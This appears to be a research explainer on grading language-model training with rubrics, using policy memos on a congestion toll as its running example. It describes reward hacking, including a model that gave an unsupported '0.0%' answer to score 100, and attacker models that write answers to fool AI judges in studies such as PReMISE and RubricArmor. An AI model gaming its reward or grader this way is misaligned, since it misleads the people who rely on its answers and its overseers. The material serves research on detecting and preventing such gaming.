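Four faults are especially likely to slip past the economist's rubric, because each can help a memo meet a presence criterion.

The first way to game the rubric is false balance. A memo can meet a criterion that requires arguments on both sides by treating every question as equally open. Most economists expected New York's toll to reduce congestion inside the zone, and it did, while the effect on air quality remains disputed. If the memo gives each question one paragraph for and one against, the mayor won't see that difference.

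A memo can meet the criterion "compares three options" by including weak options only to reject them. For example, a memo recommending a congestion charge could compare it with doing nothing and with banning all private cars, but leave out higher parking fees, which might be the strongest alternative. The comparison would make the charge look moderate without testing it.

Boilerplate caveats are the closest match to the medical results. The medical model learned to recommend seeing a doctor, and a model writing policy memos could similarly add that effects may vary with local conditions, which is true of every toll in every city. It would be more useful to state that the revenue estimate assumes no exemption for taxis, and to give the amount the city would lose by granting one.

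Invented precision can be worse, because a rubric may require it. In an example from Qin and colleagues, a question asks for a single probability, to one decimal place, that the drug ivermectin prevents certain Covid outcomes. The supplied documents report no trials on preventing infection and only very weak evidence on patients already in hospital. A language model wrote a rubric that gave full marks on one criterion for answering "0.0%", on the grounds that no trials meant no probability. Another model, told to maximise its score, gave that answer and got 100 out of 100. The honest answer, that the documents support no such figure, got 36. If a city asked for next year's toll revenue to the nearest dollar, a rubric might similarly reward an invented figure over an honest range.

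Qin and colleagues had eleven models write rubrics for 150 such questions. A rubric failed if a dishonest answer scored at least as high as the honest one. This happened on 8% of questions with the best rubric writer and 26% with the worst. These rates are uncertain, because a language model decided which answers were dishonest. On a harder set of 45 questions, replacing only that model with another raised the failure rate for the same answers from 33% to 76%.

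### Attacking the rubric before training

If a rubric's faults are hard to foresee, a developer can have a model write bad answers and see which ones the rubric accepts. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) tested general rubrics for chatbot answers this way. An attacker model writes an answer meant to score highly on a criterion while defeating its purpose. A judge marks the answer from 0 to 10, and a third model, which doesn't see the mark, decides whether the answer really exploits the criterion. The fool rate is the share of attacks that get at least 7 and that the third model confirms as exploits.

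The researchers then gave a model examples of misjudged answers and had it edit the criteria. It could add a clause about what not to reward, for instance, or cap the mark when something essential was missing. In the cautious version, they kept an edit only if it lowered the fool rate without lowering agreement among the judges on a set of test answers. A bolder version ignored agreement:

| | Fool rate | Agreement among judges (alpha) | Predicts which answer people prefer |
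|---|---|---|---|
| Original rubrics | 46.4% | 0.531 | 65.0% |
| Cautious edits | 36.0% | 0.519 | 64.9% |
| Bolder edits | 29.9% | 0.488 | 64.8% |

The cautious edits removed over a fifth of the successful attacks with almost no loss of agreement, but more than a third of the attacks still worked. The edits didn't make the rubrics any better at predicting people's preferences on ordinary answers, as expected if ordinary answers rarely exploit the wording. The fool rate is approximate, since people agreed with only 72.7% of the exploits that the third model had confirmed.

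Rubrics that judges applied consistently could still be easy to fool. Of six methods for producing rubrics, the two with the highest agreement among judges (0.58 and 0.56) had fool rates of 33% and 52%. The method with the lowest agreement (0.32) had the lowest fool rate (30%), but its criteria were of limited use because they applied to only 3% of prompts on one dataset. Three judges could agree perfectly that a memo compares three options even if two of the options were absurd.

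Roy and colleagues also found that their original rubrics were easier to game than some vaguer ones, which they attribute to specific criteria giving an attacker a precise target. This complicates the earlier advice to the economist, because specific wording helps the judge grade correctly but also defines the minimum a memo must do to pass.

*PReMISE* mended rubrics but never used them to train a model. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) did train a model with mended rubrics. Its method, RubricArmor, mends the rubric for each question before training starts. An attacker writes an answer that meets every criterion but fails the task, and names the defect. A quality judge that never sees the rubric decides whether the defect is real and serious. If it is, another model revises the rubric so that the answer loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the other valid criteria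 are still intact. The cycle runs for at most seven rounds.

On the congestion-charge rubric, the attacker might submit a memo that compares the charge with a total ban on cars. The repaired rubric could then require three options that the city can legally adopt, with the best case for each.

Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers, one known to be better, in areas such as mathematics, coding and chat. Rubrics that a model wrote in one go favoured the better answer 70.1% of the time on average, and those that had been through the attacks and repairs did so 77.1% of the time. On one group of tests, the repaired rubrics averaged 4.66 criteria, up only slightly from 4.36, so most of the gain came from better criteria rather than extra ones.

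A variation on the experiment supports the idea that faults are hard to list in the abstract. Accuracy reached only 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects without writing an answer containing them. Some of the imagined defects may have led to criteria that penalised good answers. A developer who asks a model to "add penalties for likely faults" is doing something close to this weaker version.

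The researchers then used GRPO to train three small models on 2,000 ordinary chatbot requests. The mended rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons with other machine-written rubrics. On a test that corrects for answer length, the smallest model's win rate was 15.6% before training, 18.2% after training with the unmended rubrics and 24.3% after training with the mended ones. The correction matters because longer answers were a large part of the problem in medicine.

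Yang and colleagues call this indirect evidence that gaming fell, which seems right, because an AI judge scored the results and the researchers didn't track whether rubric scores and overall quality diverged during training. The method also used one model by default as the attacker, the quality judge and the repairer. If that model lacks the information that the state assembly would block a toll, it can't write a memo with that flaw as the attacker or detect the flaw as the judge.

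### What added penalties cost

The economist could also write penalties herself. Suppose she adds a 5-point penalty for each of the four faults, matching her existing one. The rubric now gives 13 points for virtues and 25 for avoiding faults. A blank page has no faults, so it earns 25/38. A memo that meets every presence criterion but has three of the faults earns 23/38, less than the blank page.

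A memo that bad may deserve to lose. But RubricHub reports that judges often misgrade negative criteria, and if a judge sees faults that aren't there, a memo risks losing more marks the more it asserts. Training would then push the model towards memos that commit to very little.

One way around this is to let a fault cancel the credit for a strength, so that avoiding faults earns nothing by itself. The general guidelines in the research-plan experiment worked this way. In the economist's case, "compares three options" would earn its 3 points only if all three were serious, and a blank page would earn nothing.

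Telling a model to write stricter rubrics helps somewhat. Qin and colleagues added an instruction that the rubric should reward faithful handling of the evidence. On the 45 harder questions, failures fell from 36% to 22% for the best rubric writer and from 67% to 49% for another, though only the second drop was statistically significant, and only barely. Across the three models, failures caused by insufficient evidence fell from 31 to 20, while those caused by conflicting sources, like the three studies of New York's air, fell only from 27 to 23. The researchers didn't check whether the stricter rubrics also rewarded refusing to answer questions that the evidence could settle.

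### An overall judgement alongside the rubric

A judge that reads the whole memo and gives one mark can penalise a fault that the rubric doesn't list. The best-performing method of Gunjal and colleagues allows this to some extent, because the judge sees the rubric but sets a single overall mark itself. They didn't test whether the judge deducted marks for unlisted faults.

A developer could instead keep the separate verdicts and add an overall mark. Suppose the economist has still left out her penalty, and an overall judge marks drafts A to D 5, 7, 4 and 8 out of 10. If the overall mark adds up to 0.2 to the reward, Draft D moves ahead of Draft A, but A's advantage is still 0.71, so training keeps reinforcing the unsupported claim. If the reward is halved whenever the overall judge rates a memo misleading, and only A gets that rating, A's advantage falls to −0.84.

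Halving works better here because it gives the overall judge more power, but that also makes the judge's mistakes more harmful. If the judge favors confident prose, it might call an honestly hedged memo evasive and halve its score. Once the judge's mark is part of the reward, the model can learn to game that mark as well as the rubric.

It is safer to keep the overall judgement out of the reward and check whether it rises and falls with the rubric score, much as Mahmoud and colleagues did after training. The economist would read the drafts on which the two differ most, since the rubric is probably missing a criterion there. With 500 prompts, three judges and both orders of each pair, each check takes 3,000 comparisons. That is about 1.5% of the roughly 200,000 answers that had to be scored in a single pass through that study's medical training set.

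## Drift away from expert consensus, and cases where there is none

A rubric can pass every test before training and later stop matching what economists think. This can happen in four ways, each of which needs a different fix.

The trained model may start writing kinds of memos that the rubric's author never saw. For example, it might recommend that the city lease the toll to a private company for 50 years. These memos would score well on the revenue estimate because the lease brings in a large sum at once, and the economist's rubric has no item on what the city gives up.

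The judge can also change. A company may update or withdraw the model that a developer uses as a judge, and a model that judges its own answers changes as it trains. A new judge might reject traffic estimates by the city's own consultants, which the old one accepted as sourced, so a rubric with the same wording would reward different memos.

Expert opinion changes with new evidence, so a rubric can become outdated. In 2024, an economist writing a rubric for memos on New York's planned congestion toll might have required them to name residents just outside the toll zone as losers, because of diverted traffic. After the toll began, speeds on the surrounding roads mostly rose. A memo that reported this could lose marks under the old rubric.

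Finally, the "consensus" may have been an average over a real disagreement. Half of a panel might want to exempt low-paid drivers while the other half thinks exemptions defeat the purpose of the charge. A rubric that compromises between them matches nobody's opinion. This gap was there from the start, so it isn't strictly drift, but the developer may discover it only when a new expert joins.

### Revising the rubric during training

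No economist can read enough drafts to keep up with a model that changes at every step, so some researchers have a language model revise the rubric. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) started with human-written rubrics for general and scientific questions. At each step, OpenAI's o3-mini compared eight pairs of answers to a question, each pairing an answer from the current model with one from an earlier version. It turned differences that the rubric didn't cover into about eight new criteria, which counted towards the reward alongside the human ones.

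On AlpacaEval, where an AI judge marks answers to general requests, the new criteria raised the trained model's win rate from 46.4% to 55.0%. When corrected for length, the win rate rose only from 28.0% to 30.4%, so much of the gain may come from longer answers. On the GPQA-Diamond science exam, the score rose from 36.2% to 38.1%, a gain of about four questions.

Drawing criteria from one answer gave a win rate of 48.1%, and drawing them from a comparison of two answers worked better. Many of the new criteria were about practicality and feasibility, which the economist's rubric also left out.

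*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search for sources and write long reports with citations. Before training, a model searched the web on most of the questions and wrote criteria that applied throughout training. At each step, GPT-4.1 read all the drafts on a question and proposed more criteria, some to reward strengths and others to penalize bad habits, such as copying passages word for word to make the citations look accurate. A program discarded any new criterion on which every draft scored the same, and kept those with the most varied scores.

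Varied scores give GRPO something to learn from, but they don't show that a criterion matters. Scores on a yes-or-no criterion vary most when half the memos meet it. If half the memos exempt low-paid drivers, a criterion requiring that exemption would rank first when criteria are sorted by how much their scores vary, even though economists disagree about the exemption.

Training raised the model's average score on four tests of long answers from 53.9 to 65.6. Most of this gain didn't depend on revising the rubrics, since leaving out the new criteria lowered scores by at most 2 points. However, that gap was still widening during training. Shao and colleagues also report that a higher reward in training didn't always lead to better test results.

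One paper repeated part of its training with a small open model as both judge and rubric writer, and the average score after 1,000 steps was only 1.3 points lower. This is mildly reassuring for a developer who has to replace a judge. However, each run used the same judge throughout, and two judges can produce similar averages while favouring different memos.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, revised their rubrics before training instead, and concentrated on telling excellent answers from good ones. Their reason is mathematical. In the standard theory, training multiplies an answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward:

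new probability ∝ original probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

Here β controls how far the model can move from where it started. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the probability of an answer with a reward of 0.9 by a factor about 55 times as large as for an answer with a reward of 0.5. The trained model therefore mostly writes answers with high rewards, so mistakes in scoring those answers do the most harm. In the researchers' calculations, a reward that ranked only the best 10% of answers correctly could do almost as well as a perfect one.

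GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each question, compared the two highest-scoring answers from a set that stronger models had written, and added criteria to separate them. In one medical example, two answers tied until it added the criterion that the patient needs urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. Four rounds of these revisions, with answers from a variety of models, raised the trained model's win rate against a fixed rival from 37.2% to 49.6% in finance and from 21.7% to 34.4% in medicine. GPT-4.1 also judged those wins, so a smaller gain on PRBench's finance tasks, from 26.9% to 30.2%, is better evidence because professionals wrote PRBench's rubrics.

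Even with the revised rubrics, the better of two strong answers scored higher only 48 to 49% of the time, up from 40%. Ties counted as mistakes, so this isn't necessarily worse than guessing, but it suggests that rubric scores still often fail to separate strong answers. Separating strong policy memos is also risky, because two excellent memos on tolls may differ mainly in their values. A criterion that separates them would then reward one side's values as if they were quality.

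### Who checks a criterion that no expert wrote

None of these methods has an expert approve each new criterion before it affects training, and such approval would be hard to arrange. At eight criteria per question in each of three passes, the method of Rezaei and colleagues would produce about 81,000 criteria for their 3,364 training questions. An expert who spent a minute on each would need more than 1,300 hours.

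They checked the trained model instead, using separate questions with human-written rubrics that no model had revised. On the scientific questions, it scored 41.5 with the new criteria and 39.2 without them. This kind of check would catch a revision that made answers worse by the original standard, but it could miss a new bias on a point the original rubric doesn't cover.

Other researchers test the criteria themselves. In *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026), a new criterion is valid only if answers that meet it are more often correct. That test requires an answer key, which policy memos don't have. *SkillCoach* (2026) compares rubrics for AI agents with key points that people had listed. Revising the rubrics raised their coverage of those points from 71.6% to 83.7%. However, another language model judged the coverage, and this measure doesn't detect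 criteria that shouldn't be in the rubric.

Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* that a rubric edit can pass benchmark checks and still move a judge away from a trusted reference on other questions. They also found that models trained on the judge's verdicts inherit the shift.

Expert approval of the final rubric is not enough either. In *MetaRubric* (2026), training revised 45.2% of the HealthBench criteria. When the researchers retrained a model using only the final version, it recovered just 5.0% and 20.7% of the original gains in two comparisons. Much of the benefit apparently came from the sequence of revisions, so an expert would have to review that too. A rubric can change a great deal over that sequence. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) follows the rubric for one mathematics problem. It mostly graded the outcome at step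 50, named particular equations at step 350 and had a different structure again by step 700.

*AMARIS* (2026) has a partial safeguard in its "anchor" criteria, which the revising model can't edit, though it can edit a second set. The economist could anchor her penalty for unsupported causal claims and let a model propose additions for her approval. If she reviewed only proposals that came up in many drafts, she might have a few dozen to read instead of thousands.

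### Two economists and one reward

Revision can't repair a rubric when the experts want different things. Suppose two economists agree on how well three memos' recommendations would serve growth and equity, but not on which matters more. Economist 1 gives growth 80% of the weight, and Economist 2 gives equity 80%. The marks are out of 10:

| | Growth | Equity | Economist 1 | Economist 2 | Average weights |
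|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Memo P:** no exemptions | 10 | 2 | 8.4 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| **Memo Q:** broad exemptions | 2 | 10 | 3.6 | 8.4 | 6.0 |
| **Memo R:** half price for low-paid drivers | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

Averaging the weights gives R the highest score, although neither economist ranks it first. In a GRPO group of these three, R would have an advantage of 1.41 and the others −0.71 each, so training would make both economists' favourites less likely.

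R may be a sensible compromise, since both economists rank it second. But R would still win if it scored only 6.1 on both growth and equity, even though each economist would then prefer another memo by more than 2 points. The result also depends on whom the developer recruits. With three economists of the first kind and one of the second, growth gets 65% of the weight, and P beats R by 7.2 to 7.0.

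In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter rule, that a memo wins only if it scores higher under every weighting the experts accept. P beats R whenever growth gets more than 62.5% of the weight. If the economists agreed that growth should get between 65% and 80%, P would win even if they didn't settle on an exact figure. If they accept anything from 20% to 80%, the rubric doesn't determine a winner, and the judge should withhold a verdict or state the trade-off it is assuming.

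AI judges often pick a winner when criteria conflict, even if told not to. Researchers told six open models which of two answers was better on each of five criteria, and instructed them to withhold a verdict if each answer was better on something. The models got every clear case right but still picked a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 such conflicts. Whenever a model kept its choice after the answers swapped places, it had chosen the answer that won on more criteria, a rule the instructions had banned. Models that reasoned before answering made this mistake twice in 9,720 judgements. But in 29.8% of 400 conflicts, GPT-6.1-sol, a leading reasoning model, failed to state the trade-off it had used when given ordinary answers and no rule for trading off the criteria.

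The economists in the table gave the same marks, but real experts may not, and no choice of weights will fix that. Pan and colleagues took human ratings of pairs of answers in which one answer was marked at least as high on every criterion and higher on some. The higher-marked answer failed to match a person's overall preference only 0.6% of the time when the marks were that person's own, but 28.8% of the time when they were the average of other people's marks.

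### When experts reject the standard or read it differently

Experts can also object to a criterion itself. In *PolicyPad*, Feng, Kuo and colleagues (2025) asked 22 specialists in mental health and law to write rules for how an AI model should answer people who need help. (The paper calls these rules "policies", but they aren't public policy.) The researchers supplied some standards for good rules, including that they draw on real professional practice.

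Mental health specialists used this standard to add techniques from therapy. Some lawyers rejected it because lawyers' ethical rules don't apply to AI systems, and one suggested removing it. Another pointed out that under those rules the model couldn't even begin to suggest answers. A developer who averaged everyone's 1-to-5 ratings of the standard would have missed this objection.

Feng and colleagues also found that the specialists, who worked in groups of two to four, rarely challenged one another. They accepted every rule the software's AI suggested, and one said that even imperfect suggestions had given the group ideas. Agreement in a meeting is therefore weak evidence of consensus, so a developer should collect each economist's opinion before the group meets.

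Clearer definitions help with some disagreements. In *The Model as One Rater Among Several*, Gara (2026) had nine language models place Middle Eastern parties and politicians on political scales from −10 to 10, treating each model as one fallible rater. Adding written definitions of the scales reduced the average gap between two raters from 2.81 points to 2.50. Overall, the nine models agreed closely (an alpha of 0.86). Gara doesn't claim that this agreement makes the scores right. Models can share a bias, as those that marked the Cambridge essays did, and people have not yet validated the scores.

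The models disagreed most sharply about parties that had toppled a government. They agreed on the facts, but some measured a party's attitude to the old order and others its attitude to the new one. Gara attributes about two-thirds of the widest disagreements to interpretation, and argues that no sharper definition could remove them because choosing an interpretation is itself political.

The economist's criterion "identifies who would lose" has a similar problem. Drivers lose from a toll compared with using the road for free, as they do today, but arguably not compared with paying for the delay they cause other people. People who disagree about tolls also disagree about which baseline to use, so rewording the criterion would only lead them to disagree about the rubric too.

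### What to reward when experts disagree

One option is to keep several rubrics and let the client choose. The judge applies Economist 2's weights if the city's request puts low-paid drivers first, and Economist 1's if it puts growth first. The model can then learn to write P for one client and Q for another, instead of R for everyone. This takes more expert time, and it only works if clients state their priorities. The rubrics should also use the same factual criteria, or the model may learn to slant the evidence to suit each client.

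Another option is to report the disagreement but leave the contested item out of the reward. In Gara's dataset, a party's score is left blank on any scale that doesn't apply to it, because a zero would record a centrist position in a debate the party has no part in. Similarly, scoring a contested recommendation 5 out of 10 would give a memo that divides the experts the same score as one they all find mediocre. Leaving the item blank avoids this, but the model then gets no training on the questions where judgement matters most.

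A developer can also reward the analysis separately from the conclusion. For example, a criterion could require the memo to show how its ranking of the options changes if equity counts for more, whichever option it recommends. Both economists could accept that criterion. To test such a rubric, the developer could keep a memo's analysis but change its recommendation, adding the value judgement needed to support the new one. If the rubric works as intended, the score should barely change.

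This seems the best default for a contested toll, but the separation is never complete, because deciding which effects to analyse already involves values. Factual mistakes should still lower the reward, for example when a memo wrongly concludes that New York's toll doubled traffic speeds.

### Whether consensus deserves to be the target

Experts can agree and be wrong, especially about the future. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. On average they did little better than chance and worse than simple statistical rules. Specialists hardly outperformed well-informed outsiders. In 2011 Tetlock and colleagues started a forecasting programme, the Good Judgment Project, and found that some volunteers predicted consistently well without being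 specialists, and that training and teamwork improved accuracy.

Even if a panel of economists agrees on how much a toll will raise in 2030, a developer shouldn't treat the panel's estimate as an answer key, because a model rewarded for matching it would learn the panel's mistakes along with its knowledge.

One reply is that experts are better at judging analysis than at predicting outcomes. An economist who can't forecast the revenue can still find a mistake in how a memo estimated it. Tetlock's results partly support this. Forecasters who drew on many ideas and admitted doubts did better than those who fitted everything into one big theory, so how people reason partly predicts how accurate they will be. However, those forecasters weren't rewarded for sounding open-minded, and a model that is could learn false balance instead.

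The reply also needs evidence that memos experts rate highly contain better predictions. A developer could require each memo to include a few dated forecasts, such as the average peak speed in the zone after a year, and score them as the results come in. The scores would arrive too late to use as a reward, but after a few years they would show whether forecasts in the experts' favourite memos were more accurate than those in the rest. They wouldn't settle questions of value, on which economists have no special authority.

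### A blind regrading audit

To detect drift during training, a developer can have experts periodically review new memos. Before training, the economist recruits four colleagues who did not help write the rubric and sets aside 40 questions that the model will never train on. Every 100 steps, the model writes a memo on each question. Two of the colleagues separately read each memo alongside the one the model wrote on the same question 100 steps earlier. They see the two memos in random order, without scores or any sign of which is newer.

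Each colleague records which memo they would rather send to the mayor and why, then grades the newer one with the rubric. If they differ, a third colleague decides. The AI judge grades the same memos. The colleagues and the judge also regrade 20 memos from before training, which helps to identify the cause of any drift:

| What the audit finds | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The judge and colleagues still agree on the old memos but not on the new ones | The model writes in ways that the rubric or judge can't handle |
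| The judge's verdicts on the old memos have changed, but the colleagues' haven't | The judge has changed |
| The colleagues' verdicts on the old memos have changed in the same direction | Expert opinion has moved |
| The colleagues have disagreed with one another since the first audit | There was no consensus |

Grading forty memos on five criteria gives 200 verdicts. Suppose the judge and the colleagues agreed on 90% of them in the first audit. Chance could easily move that figure by 5 points in a later audit, but probably not by 10. A reasonable rule is to pause training and grade a second batch after a fall of 5 points, and to stop training after a fall of 10. If the colleagues also agree less with one another, the developer should find out which criteria they disagree on and drop those from the reward before attributing the fall to the judge.

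Agreement can also hold steady while the memos get worse, because the judge and the colleagues apply the same incomplete rubric. Training should therefore also stop if the colleagues prefer the older memo in at least 26 of the 40 pairs while the judge's scores are rising. If the older and newer memos were equally good, the colleagues would prefer the older one that often in about 4% of audits. Over ten audits, the chance of at least one false alarm is about one in three, so the developer should repeat the comparison on new questions before discarding the newer model.

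If each comparison takes an hour, as it did in GDPval, an audit takes at least 80 hours of expert time. A developer who can't do this every 100 steps should run audits less often rather than make them smaller, because with only 10 pairs, the older memos would win 7 or more by luck about 17% of the time.
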